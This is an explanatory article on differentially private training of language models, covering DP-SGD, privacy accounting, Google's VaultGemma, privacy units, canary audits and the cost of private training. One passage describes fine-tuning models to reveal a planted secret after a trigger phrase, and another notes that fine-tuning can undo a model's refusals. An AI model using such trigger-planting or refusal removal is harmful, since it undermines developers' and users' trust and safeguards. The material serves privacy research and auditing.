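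Calculating the separate gradients also takes extra work, because ordinary software calculates only the average for the batch. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a free library that handles the clipping, noise and batch selection. Google used parts of the library to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, with DP from the start, and released the model in September 2025.

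### Why the batches must be random

An observer who doesn't know whether a record was in a batch learns less from the update. Suppose one update has an ε of 2 when the record is certain to be in the batch, and the program instead includes each record with a probability of 1%. In the other 99% of cases the record has no effect. The probability of any result can therefore be at most

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 7.39 = 1.064$$

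times what it would be without the record. This lowers the ε of the update from 2 to 0.062, and δ also falls by a factor of 100.

The calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record has the same chance of joining each batch, independently of the other records and batches. Batch sizes then vary, which is inconvenient for software built around fixed sizes. Most training systems instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, so every record appears exactly once per pass.

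*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers commonly shuffle their data but state the ε for Poisson sampling, even though the true privacy loss can be much larger. In tests on about 46 million online advertising records, the two methods gave similar accuracy with the same amount of noise, but to achieve the same guarantee, shuffling needed more noise at low ε and less at high ε. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) reports that most practical implementations still have this mismatch, so an advertised ε may be too low if the developer doesn't explain how it formed the batches.

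Chua and colleagues found a way to use Poisson sampling with fixed-size batches. Their method pads batches that are too small with blank examples that have no effect, discards the excess from batches that are too large, and slightly increases δ to account for the discarding. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in Google's announcement of VaultGemma that the team began with uniform batches, then switched to this method to get the best guarantee with the least noise.

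VaultGemma's records are sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its dataset of 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion of them, which gives each sequence roughly one chance in 25,000 of joining any particular batch. Chua and colleagues give a formula for an update without random sampling, in which Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*:

$$\delta = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma} - \sigma\varepsilon\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma} - \sigma\varepsilon\right)$$

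Without random sampling, a single update with VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 would have a δ of about 0.19 at an ε of 2, far too high to be a useful guarantee. Google reports a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the same ε for the entire training run of 100,000 updates, which used random sampling.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Each update reveals a little more about the training data. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the ε values of all the updates, and likewise the δ values, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. But 10,000 updates with an ε of 0.062 each would give a total ε of 620, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection.

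The simple sum assumes that every update reveals as much as it possibly could, always in the same direction. In fact, the noise sometimes makes a record look present and sometimes absent. For a result *o*, the privacy loss is

$$c(o) = \ln \frac{\Pr[M(D) = o]}{\Pr[M(D') = o]}$$

A positive loss is evidence for dataset *D*, and a negative loss is evidence for *D′*. Over many updates, positive and negative losses partly cancel, so the total grows much more slowly than the number of updates.

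To make use of this, Abadi and colleagues invented the moments accountant. For each update *t* and a range of positive numbers λ, it calculates a limit on how large the privacy loss is likely to be:

$$\alpha_t(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda c}\right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the possible results, and the accountant uses the worst pair of datasets. These limits can simply be added up over all updates. The accountant then converts the sum into a δ for any chosen ε, using whichever λ gives the lowest value:

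$$\delta = \min_{\lambda} \exp\left(\sum_t \alpha_t(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\right)$$

For 10,000 updates with a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 4 and a δ of 10⁻⁵, this method gives an ε of 1.26. The best earlier method gives 9.34 for the same training run, so the whole improvement comes from a better proof. Quadrupling the number of updates to 40,000 roughly doubles ε, to 2.55.

For VaultGemma, Google used a newer accountant that tracks the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. Developers often choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of updates first, and the software then finds the smallest noise multiplier that meets the privacy target.

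### Why VaultGemma needed half a million sequences per batch

Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), lists the settings of the training run:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.6143481 |
| Updates | 100,000 |
| ε | 2.0 |
| δ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the sum however many examples are in the batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. The noise left in each entry of VaultGemma's average gradient has a standard deviation of

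$$\frac{\sigma C}{B} = \frac{0.614\,C}{517{,}989} \approx 0.0000012\,C$$

This is about 1.2 millionths of the clipping length *C*, but the gradient has about a billion entries, each with its own noise. The length of the combined noise grows with the square root of the number of entries, so it comes to about 4% of *C*. With the same multiplier and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 times *C*. The average of the clipped gradients can't be much longer than *C*, so most of the update would be noise.

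Developers can't avoid large batches by making σ very small. Ertan and van Dijk proved that if a program shuffles its data and makes *M* updates in one pass, then either

$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \ln M}}$$

or a sufficiently well-informed observer can do substantially better than chance at detecting a record. For 10,000 updates, the threshold is 0.23. Below it, such an observer could keep both false alarms and misses to about 27%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even with a million updates, the threshold only falls to 0.19. Poisson sampling has the same limitation, up to a constant factor.

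Larger batches eventually stop helping too. A bigger batch contains a larger share of the dataset, which weakens the effect of random sampling. Abadi and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a noise multiplier is sufficient if it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{q\sqrt{T \ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where *q* is the sampling rate and *T* is the number of updates. If σ has to grow in this way, doubling the batch also doubles the noise, and the noise in the average stays the same. At that point, the developer needs more data or a higher ε to make further progress.

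*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how noise affects models of different sizes, then used the results to compare ways to allocate the same amount of computation. A model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295 examples, close to the usual recommendation for training without DP, performed very poorly at most values of ε. With DP, the best model was typically at least ten times smaller than without it, because more of the computation had to go into large batches.

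For VaultGemma, Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that it could use larger batches. Each of its 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per update, for a maximum of 524,288 sequences. That is about 6,300 more than the expected batch size. The batch size varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 720, so the program would almost never have had to discard a sequence.

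*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) says that the usefulness of DP-SGD for language models still "hinges on very large batch sizes". It uses VaultGemma as its reference point for DP pretraining.

### Why later processing can't weaken the guarantee

Once the clinic has a noisy count of 42.7, it can round the count to 43 without revealing anything more about Ana. The same is true of any calculation on a DP result that doesn't use the original data again, a property called post-processing. To prove it, let *f* be the calculation and *S* a set of possible final results. Then *f*(*M*(*D*)) is in *S* exactly when *M*(*D*) is in the set of results that *f* maps into *S*. The definition of DP applies to every set of results, including this one, so *f*(*M*(*D*)) satisfies it with the same ε and δ. If *f* involves randomness of its own, the argument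 works for each possible outcome of that randomness.

For a language model, *M*(*D*) is the weights, and *f* can be anything people later do with them. The bound holds even if they query the model a million times, read its token probabilities, fine-tune it on other data or publish it. It covers all the queries together, so asking more questions doesn't weaken it. If someone who queries the model repeatedly would have a 1% chance of guessing a phone number from a model trained without the record, then at ε = 2 the chance with the record is at most 7.4% plus δ.

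Google could publish VaultGemma's weights without weakening its privacy guarantee, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can undo its refusals by fine-tuning. Abadi and colleagues designed DP-SGD to protect against attackers who have the weights, know how the developer trained the model and may even control every training record except the one being protected. The usual analysis assumes a still stronger attacker, who also sees the noisy gradient from every update.

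The guarantee depends on not using the protected data again. If a developer fine-tunes the model on the same record, that second use adds its own privacy loss, which has no limit without DP. *VaultGemma* warns that applying DP only during fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data exposed, because the model may already have memorized it.

Dividing the noisy sum at the end of an update can break the privacy guarantee if the program calculates the divisor from the actual number of records. Adding one record then slightly changes the scale of the noise. An observer gets a separate sample of that noise from every weight, so with enough weights the change can become detectable. Dividing by a fixed number is post-processing and preserves the guarantee.

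Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, tested four published implementations, three of which relied on Opacus, a widely used library from Meta. They repeatedly ran the update step on pairs of small datasets that differed in one record, then tried to tell from the results which dataset the program had used. For all four implementations, they succeeded more often than the claimed guarantee allowed. They used small datasets because the test would have taken too much computation on large ones, and a single record also changes the divisor more when there are few records. VaultGemma's accounting compares two datasets of equal size, one of which has a record blanked out, so a divisor based on the dataset's size would be the same for both. Other developers can avoid the problem by choosing the divisor before they look at the data.

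## What a differential privacy guarantee covers

The protection a DP guarantee gives a person depends on the privacy unit, which is what the developer counts as one record. The unit could be a sentence, a document or everything one person has written. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. For each sequence, Google guarantees an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

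These sequences often don't match the original documents. According to *VaultGemma*, Google packed short documents together and split long ones. If a newsletter gives Ana Ruiz's phone number twice within one sequence, a single guarantee covers both mentions. A mention ten pages later falls into another sequence, which has its own guarantee. Google also weighted its sources by quality, so some documents entered the training data more than once, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times, but some appeared up to seven times.

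### Seven copies of a phone number

Suppose an attacker knows the area code of a phone number but not the other seven digits. A model trained without the page that contains the number would guess them with a probability κ of 1 in 10 million. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show that if the page is in the training data, the attacker's chance is at most

$$\delta + e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$$

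With one copy of the page, the limit is about 7.4 in 10 million, and δ makes almost no difference. The attacker can prompt the model as often as they like but can submit only one final answer. An attacker who can check 1,000 candidate numbers starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the limit rises to 7.4 in 10,000.

If the page occurs *k* times, the limit has to allow for the influence of all *k* records. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) gives the general rule for groups, which turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into a guarantee of

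$$(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$$

for *k* records. The table applies this rule to the phone number. It leaves out δ, which would add less than one percentage point to any of the limits.

| Copies of the page | Combined ε | Highest possible chance of guessing the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in 10 million |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in 10 million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 in 10 million |
| 7 | 14 | 12% |
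| 8 | 16 | 89% |
| 9 | 18 | No limit |

Each extra copy multiplies the limit by 7.4, which helps the attacker almost as much as learning one more digit. With nine copies, the calculated limit on the probability is greater than 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

The 12% for seven copies is an upper limit, not a prediction of how often VaultGemma would reveal such a number. The general rule has to hold for every training method with an ε of 2, including one designed to leak this particular page. It also doesn't account for how DP-SGD picks its batches. Each of VaultGemma's sequences had about one chance in 25,000 of being included in any given batch, so the chance that two of the seven copies ever appeared in the same batch during 100,000 updates was only about 1 in 300.

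Privacy accounting that includes the randomness of the batches can therefore prove a tighter limit. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* outlines such a method, and *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) develops it further. Google has published VaultGemma's guarantee only for single sequences, so the tighter limit for seven copies is unknown.

In experiments, models trained with DP have leaked far less than the group rule allows. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times in the fine-tuning data of four small models, then prompted each model with the text that came before the planted item. Without DP, Gemma-2-2B reproduced 88.1% of the items that had occurred ten times. A Llama model trained with gradient clipping but no added noise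 still reproduced every item that had occurred 50 times. With full DP at an ε of 5, the four models reproduced none of the planted items in 9,600 tests.

At ten copies, the group rule would give Noor and colleagues' models a combined ε of 50, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. The lack of leaks is encouraging, but the rule does not guarantee it. Even the more thorough test used only ten randomly sampled answers per item, and a persistent attacker could try many more.

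A number may also appear on the web far more than seven times, including on pages that deduplication can't match. Each of those pages counts as at least one separate unit.

### Private information that crosses records

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that no choice of unit solves this problem, because private information in text has no fixed borders. In their example, Alice texts her friend Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. If the unit is everything Alice has written, the guarantee doesn't cover Bob's messages. Even a unit that included her whole conversation with Bob would miss the one between Bob and Charlie.

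Sometimes the person at risk hasn't written any of the text. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an Enron employee gave a coworker a spouse's social security number. A guarantee for everything the employee wrote would cover that email, but not a reply that quoted it.

The group rule also protects information less when more people share it, although it can be just as sensitive. More than 300 journalists corresponded about the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before publishing. If a model trained on their emails had an ε of 2 for each journalist, the combined ε for a source all 300 had discussed would be 600.

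Brown and colleagues write that the unit of protection would ideally be the secret itself, wherever it occurred. But a developer would then have to find every reference to Alice's divorce, including indirect ones such as a question about who will get custody of the children. Scrubbing fails on this kind of text. Searching for secrets would also give up one attraction of DP, which is that nobody has to decide which passages are sensitive.

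This objection doesn't affect the mathematics of DP. Brown and colleagues agree that training with DP is better for an individual than training the same model without it, but they dispute the claim that the resulting model preserves privacy. They are most persuasive about gossip, news and group conversations. DP suits a private search history much better, since its secrets may occur nowhere else. Brown and colleagues propose training only on text that people intended for the public, though they admit that such text is hard to separate from the rest of the web.

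### Pretraining on "public" web text

Many developers avoid the drawbacks of private pretraining by applying DP only when they fine-tune. They treat the web text used in pretraining as public and protect only the new data. This can greatly improve accuracy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, cite an image classifier that was trained from scratch with an ε of 8 and was right 39.2% of the time. Another, pretrained without DP on four billion web images, reached 86.8% with a stricter ε of 1.

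Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chats with an extremely strong privacy guarantee (ε = 0.1). Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company could truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the chats. The company is invented, but GPT-2 did memorize the phone number of a real Peter W., who had given it years earlier in a report to the government.

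Some people whose text is on the web never chose to publish it. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political subjects, and the participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them. Tramèr and colleagues worry that if "private" models leak such material, people will also lose trust in differential privacy where it covers all the data, as in a census.

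They also suspect that standard tests exaggerate the benefit of public pretraining. In one common test, researchers pretrain on the image collection ImageNet and treat a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, as private. But every category in CIFAR-10 also occurs in ImageNet, so the model has already learned to recognize cats, for example, before it trains on the private images. Hospital records may have much less in common with the web. Later work did get good results on medical images, but didn't compare them with those of a model trained from scratch with DP.

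Pretraining with DP would extend the guarantee to Peter W.'s report, but Damien Desfontaines, who writes the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, doubts that this can protect people robustly. He writes in *Five things privacy experts know about AI* that a developer who wants to protect individuals must know which data comes from whom, which he calls "fundamentally impossible" for text collected from the open web. He recommends using DP for fine-tuning on a well-understood dataset or, better still, training a smaller model entirely on such data.

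The VaultGemma team argues that pretraining should be private because a language model sees most of its training data at that stage, and anyone can search an open-weight model for what it memorized then. This argument answers Tramèr and colleagues better than it answers Desfontaines. The team writes that private pretraining keeps a model from being overly influenced by "any single document or user's data", but VaultGemma's guarantee covers only individual sequences.

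Even so, the sequence guarantee is useful for a number that occurs once on an obscure page. It limits the risk without anyone having to find the number or identify its owner, which neither deduplication nor scrubbing can do. A person whose details appear on hundreds of pages gets much less protection.

VaultGemma's guarantee also doesn't cover data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without DP, it reproduced 45.8% of the items that occurred 50 times in the new data.

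### Protecting everything from one person

Person-level DP, usually called user-level DP, treats all of one person's data as a single record. It is feasible when a developer can link each piece of text to a person, for instance through an account or patient number. Google has used it in small language models that run on users' devices, according to *Learning To Generate Image Embeddings With User-Level Differential Privacy* (Xu, Collins et al.). *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) notes that most DP research still focuses on protecting individual examples.

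The difference between a per-record and a per-person guarantee matters because some people contribute far more text than others. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical notes with an ε of 2 per note. A patient with one note has an ε of 2, but under the general group rule a patient with 200 notes has an ε of 400. Patients who are more ill tend to have more notes, so the guarantee protects them less.

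*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to give everyone the same guarantee, one of which is to cap the number of records per person and apply the group rule. With a cap of ten notes and a target ε of 2 per patient, the hospital would have to train with an ε of 0.2 per note and discard most of its sickest patients' notes.

The other way is to change DP-SGD so that it samples people instead of records. For each person in a batch, the program calculates gradients for a few of their records, then clips the person's combined contribution. This gives a patient with 200 notes the same maximum influence on an update as a patient with one.

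*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compared sampling by person with sampling by example. For sampling by example, it calculated the privacy guarantee with a more exact method than the group rule. Sampling by example did better in some settings, but sampling by person did significantly better when the developer needed a strong guarantee or had a lot of computing power. Sampling by person also worked well for people whose examples varied widely.

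The unit is simpler to choose if every document belongs to a different person. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* uses a whole document as the unit in its fine-tuning experiments to represent this case. The hospital in the example would have to group its notes by patient, because grouping them by the doctor who wrote them would mainly protect the doctors. Even then, a note about one patient may mention a relative's illness, and that note would not be part of the relative's unit.

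### Testing the guarantee with planted records

The ε that a developer reports is an upper limit, and it is valid only if the software works as intended. An audit attacks the trained model to find a lower limit on the true value. The auditor invents records, called canaries, plants some of them in the training data, and then tries to tell from the model which ones were included.

Early audits of DP-SGD trained many models with and without a canary, and one method needed thousands of training runs, according to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026). So many runs are impractical for a large language model. Newer audits plant many independent canaries in a single run, each of which is a separate test.

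Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, used this method on models that they fine-tuned with a theoretical ε of 4:

1. They generated 1,000 canaries and inserted a random half of them into the training data.
2. They trained the model with DP-SGD.
3. They measured how well the finished model predicted each canary, and made 100 guesses about which ones it had seen.
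4. They converted the number of correct guesses into a lower limit for ε.

The conversion works because DP limits how often such guesses can be right. If each canary had a 50% chance of being in the data and δ is negligible, the probability of a correct guess is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

If a record is equally likely to have been included in or left out of the training data, an ε of 1 means that nobody can guess which with more than 73% accuracy. For an ε of 4, the limit is 98%. If an auditor is right clearly more often than 73% of the time, the true ε must be above 1.

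In Panda and colleagues' audit, the most reliable canaries ended in a token that occurred nowhere else in the training data. In four experiments with GPT-2, they gave an average lower limit on ε of 0.97 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.09 for canaries that ended in a random ordinary token. An auditor who had used only the second kind would have found almost no leakage in the same kind of training.

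The true ε could be anywhere from about 1 to 4. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, since even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown an ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. The conditions favoured the auditors, because the model trained on each canary about 100 times. When it trained on each one about once, the audit found nothing. VaultGemma trained on each sequence about four times on average, so a similar audit of its pretraining might find little even if the model did leak.

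Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual but mostly coherent texts as canaries. In some of their tests with DP, only these canaries gave a significant signal of leakage. Because the texts are invented, an auditor can also put each one in the training data many times without endangering anyone's privacy, and so test how well the training protects a secret that occurs in several records.

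An audit can disprove a guarantee by finding a lower limit on ε that is higher than the value the developer reported, but it can't confirm one. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and recommend using DP-SGD as well.

### Detecting a record and extracting its contents

Most of these audits measure membership inference, but someone whose phone number is in the training data is more likely to worry about extraction. Che and colleagues proved that a model can do badly on either test and well on the other.

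For example, a model might learn that each of the seven unknown digits is one of four possibilities, without favouring the right one. The probability it assigns to the true number would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 16,384, a roughly 600-fold increase that a membership test could easily detect. But an attacker with one guess would almost certainly be wrong. When Che and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on data with a similar structure, a membership test picked out the secrets perfectly, but 16 guesses per secret recovered only one secret in 16.

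They also created the opposite case by fine-tuning two models to produce a secret after a trigger phrase. The models gave the secret at least 98% of the time after the trigger, but never after the text that preceded it in its supposed source document. When the secret was only one or two tokens long, the best standard membership test detected 8% to 23% of the secrets at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Planting a secret this way requires control of the training, so the result is mainly a warning about dishonest or compromised developers.

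Noor and colleagues found a milder version of the mismatch in ordinary fine-tuning without DP. One recent membership test scored 0.544 at predicting which planted items the models would reproduce, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Extraction tests can mislead too, if the planted secret, or canary, is easy to guess. In a Pythia model that Che and colleagues trained with an ε of 4, guessing from the context alone reproduced 32.1% of the more predictable canaries but none of the 39 least predictable ones. An auditor who recovered a predictable canary would therefore learn nothing about leakage.

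DP limits both kinds of attack, but it protects less against extraction when the information is easier to guess. With an ε of 2 and one copy of the page, the seven digits remain almost impossible to guess. If the page instead contained one of ten equally likely diagnoses, the attacker would start with a 10% chance of guessing it, and the same guarantee would allow that chance to rise as high as 74%.

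## What private training costs

VaultGemma is the best measurement so far of what it costs to pretrain a language model with DP. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model on the data mixture it had used for Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The results on four of the tests were:

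| Test | Task | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a short text | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer multiple-choice school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA | Choose the best answer about a social situation | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

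The largest loss is in factual recall. Random guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag, and VaultGemma's lead over guessing was 39% of Gemma 3's. On ARC-Easy, its lead was 58% of Gemma 3's. TriviaQA is not multiple choice, so guessing scores close to zero. VaultGemma's score there was 28% of Gemma 3's.

Google says VaultGemma performs as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is fair on average, but GPT-2 scored nearly nine points higher than VaultGemma on HellaSwag and five points lower on TriviaQA.

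In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization. Google ran the standard 50-token test on about a million training passages, and VaultGemma never produced the right continuation, even when the test allowed small differences. The test doesn't measure memorization of short items such as phone numbers. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages, though the newer ones reproduced fewer. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe, so later improvements to the recipe can't explain its result.

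### How much of the loss comes from privacy

Gemma 3 is newer than the Gemma 2 models on which Google based VaultGemma, so part of its lead may come from better data or training methods. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* also compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has twice as many parameters.

The researchers asked each model to write encyclopedia articles on given topics. Another language model split the articles into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. These were the average percentages of supported claims:

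| Topics | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

One comparison model matches VaultGemma in size and the other in data, and both beat it by similar margins, so private training is probably the main cause of the gap. The science result is the most discouraging because VaultGemma scored no better than GPT-2 on articles from after 2020, which VaultGemma probably trained on and GPT-2 could not have. The automatic checker often disagreed with human readers about whether a source supported a claim, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

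Comparing models of equal size also leaves out much of the extra computation that DP training uses. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. A common approximation multiplies parameters by tokens by six to estimate the number of operations, which gives about 3 × 10²³ here. A standard rule for training without DP is to use 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the same computation could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters.

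### Why factual recall falls most

Suppose one training sequence gives the birthplace of a minor poet and another gives Ana Ruiz's phone number. Neither detail appears anywhere else or can be inferred from the surrounding text. DP-SGD limits the influence of both sequences in the same way, because it has no information about which is private. No choice of ε would let the model learn the birthplace but not the phone number.

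Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* acknowledges that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, though it can usually provide a fact that occurs in many. This explains why scores fall more on TriviaQA than on ARC-Easy. Grammar and common scientific ideas occur in millions of sequences, while the answer to a trivia question may occur in only a few.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* tested how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy (DP) learns it. It trained a small GPT-2 model for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without DP, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that occurred 900 times in total.

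These thresholds don't apply to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at an ε of 2. The invented facts made up only 580 sentences per pass, and DP needs far more data than that to work well. The experiment does show that noise can stop a model from learning a fact at all, rather than just slowing the learning.

A model that hasn't learned a fact will often give a wrong answer rather than no answer. The same researchers found that private fine-tuning spread the model's predictions over more possible next tokens. They showed how this can happen with a toy model that chooses each word using counts of how often words followed one another in its training text. Adding noise to the counts gave positive counts to some word pairs that had never occurred, so the model began to combine people, foods and places into false statements. More noise produced more false statements.

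### Small models and huge batches

Scaling laws predict how well a model will perform from the resources spent on training it. McKenna and colleagues worked out such laws for DP by training BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters. They measured the loss, or prediction error, as a function of three quantities:

$$L = L\left(M,\; T,\; \frac{\sigma}{B}\right)$$

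*M* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of updates, and the noise ratio is the noise multiplier σ divided by the batch size *B*.

For each model size and noise ratio, they fitted the curve

$$L = E + \frac{A}{T^{\alpha}}$$

to the measured losses, where *E*, *A* and α are constants. As training continues, the second term shrinks and the loss approaches *E*. They then compared different ways of spending a fixed amount of computation *C*, which for sequences of *S* tokens is approximately

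$$C = 6 \cdot M \cdot B \cdot S \cdot T$$

A developer who halves the model size can double the batch size with the same computation. With DP, this often helps more than the extra parameters would, because doubling the batch can nearly halve the noise ratio. Without DP, the larger model is usually better, since larger batches eventually bring little benefit. With 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without DP.

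Private training therefore uses much more text per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that a good ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. VaultGemma's ratio was about 53,000. Google refined the method for VaultGemma by testing seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise. Its prediction of the final loss was within 1% of the actual loss.

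More computation eventually does little to improve a privately trained model. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. To improve it further, the developer would need data from more people or a higher ε, and doubling either would reduce the noise by about the same amount. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. More computation alone would not let Google bring VaultGemma up to the level of a leading model while keeping its privacy guarantee.

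Giving up most of the privacy doesn't restore ordinary training. At an ε of 1,000, which guarantees no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of training tokens to model parameters still behaved more like it did at an ε of 1 than like it did without differential privacy.

### Better methods since VaultGemma

No developer seems to have pretrained a model larger than VaultGemma with DP by late 2026. Google has promoted private fine-tuning instead. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents VaultGemma as proof that DP works "at production scale" and then demonstrates how companies can fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. VaultGemma proves that a developer can complete a large private training run, but its scores are too low for most products.

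Researchers have also worked on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Muon, a recent optimizer, balances each update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a language model with 30 million parameters. Without DP, Muon was best at every batch size. With DP, it was best only at small batch sizes, and the older optimizer Adam did better near the batch size that works best for private training. If this holds for larger models, some advances in ordinary training will widen the performance gap between ordinary and private training.

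Developers often reduce the compute needed to choose a learning rate by tuning a small model and reusing its settings for a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the usual way of doing this fails with DP, because noise grows as the layers get wider while clipping keeps the useful signal from growing too. The paper's method gives the small model the same ratio of noise to signal as the large one. It worked in tests on models up to GPT-2, which are far smaller than current leading models.

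Linking the noise in successive updates can also make it less harmful, because part of it cancels out. Earlier methods that did this had to store old noise, which takes a lot of memory. *DP-λCGD* (2026) instead recreates the noise from the random number generator, and it outperformed DP-SGD with almost no extra memory. These methods improve private training or reduce the resources it needs, but none has closed a gap as large as VaultGemma's.

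### Fine-tuning costs less, except for new facts

A developer who applies DP only to fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned grammar and general knowledge. The developer can also use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a one-billion-parameter model, this can reduce the number of trained weights to about a million. The length of the combined noise vector grows with the square root of that number, so it can shrink by a factor of about 32.

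One of the best results comes from *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on the software company JetBrains' internal code. On a measure of overlap with the correct code, the original model scored 69.3. Fine-tuning raised this to 75.3 without DP and 74.8 with it, so the private model got 92% of the improvement. When a language model graded the completions, the private model got 70% of the improvement.

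The membership inference score fell from 0.901 to 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. However, the private model trained on 80,000 examples and the non-private model on 8 million. The smaller dataset may have hurt the private model's scores, while its short training may have reduced leakage regardless of the noise. The ε was about 30, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of ten trillion. Almost all the evidence for this model's privacy is that the attack failed, and a better attack might succeed.

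In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger membership test on several fine-tuning methods and found that LoRA gave some of the best protection. Without DP, the test was almost perfect. At an ε of 8, its average score was 0.73 for text unlike the pretraining data and 0.78 for similar text. At an ε of 0.1, the averages were still 0.61 and 0.64, which is hard to explain because DP at that level should limit any such test to about 0.55. The test may have detected some other difference between the text used in fine-tuning and the text that wasn't, or the private training may have had a fault.

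Private fine-tuning is much less effective at teaching a model new facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* reports fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were new to the model, fine-tuning without DP raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With DP, the share was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8, though differences this small could be due to chance. The model's existing knowledge was largely unaffected.

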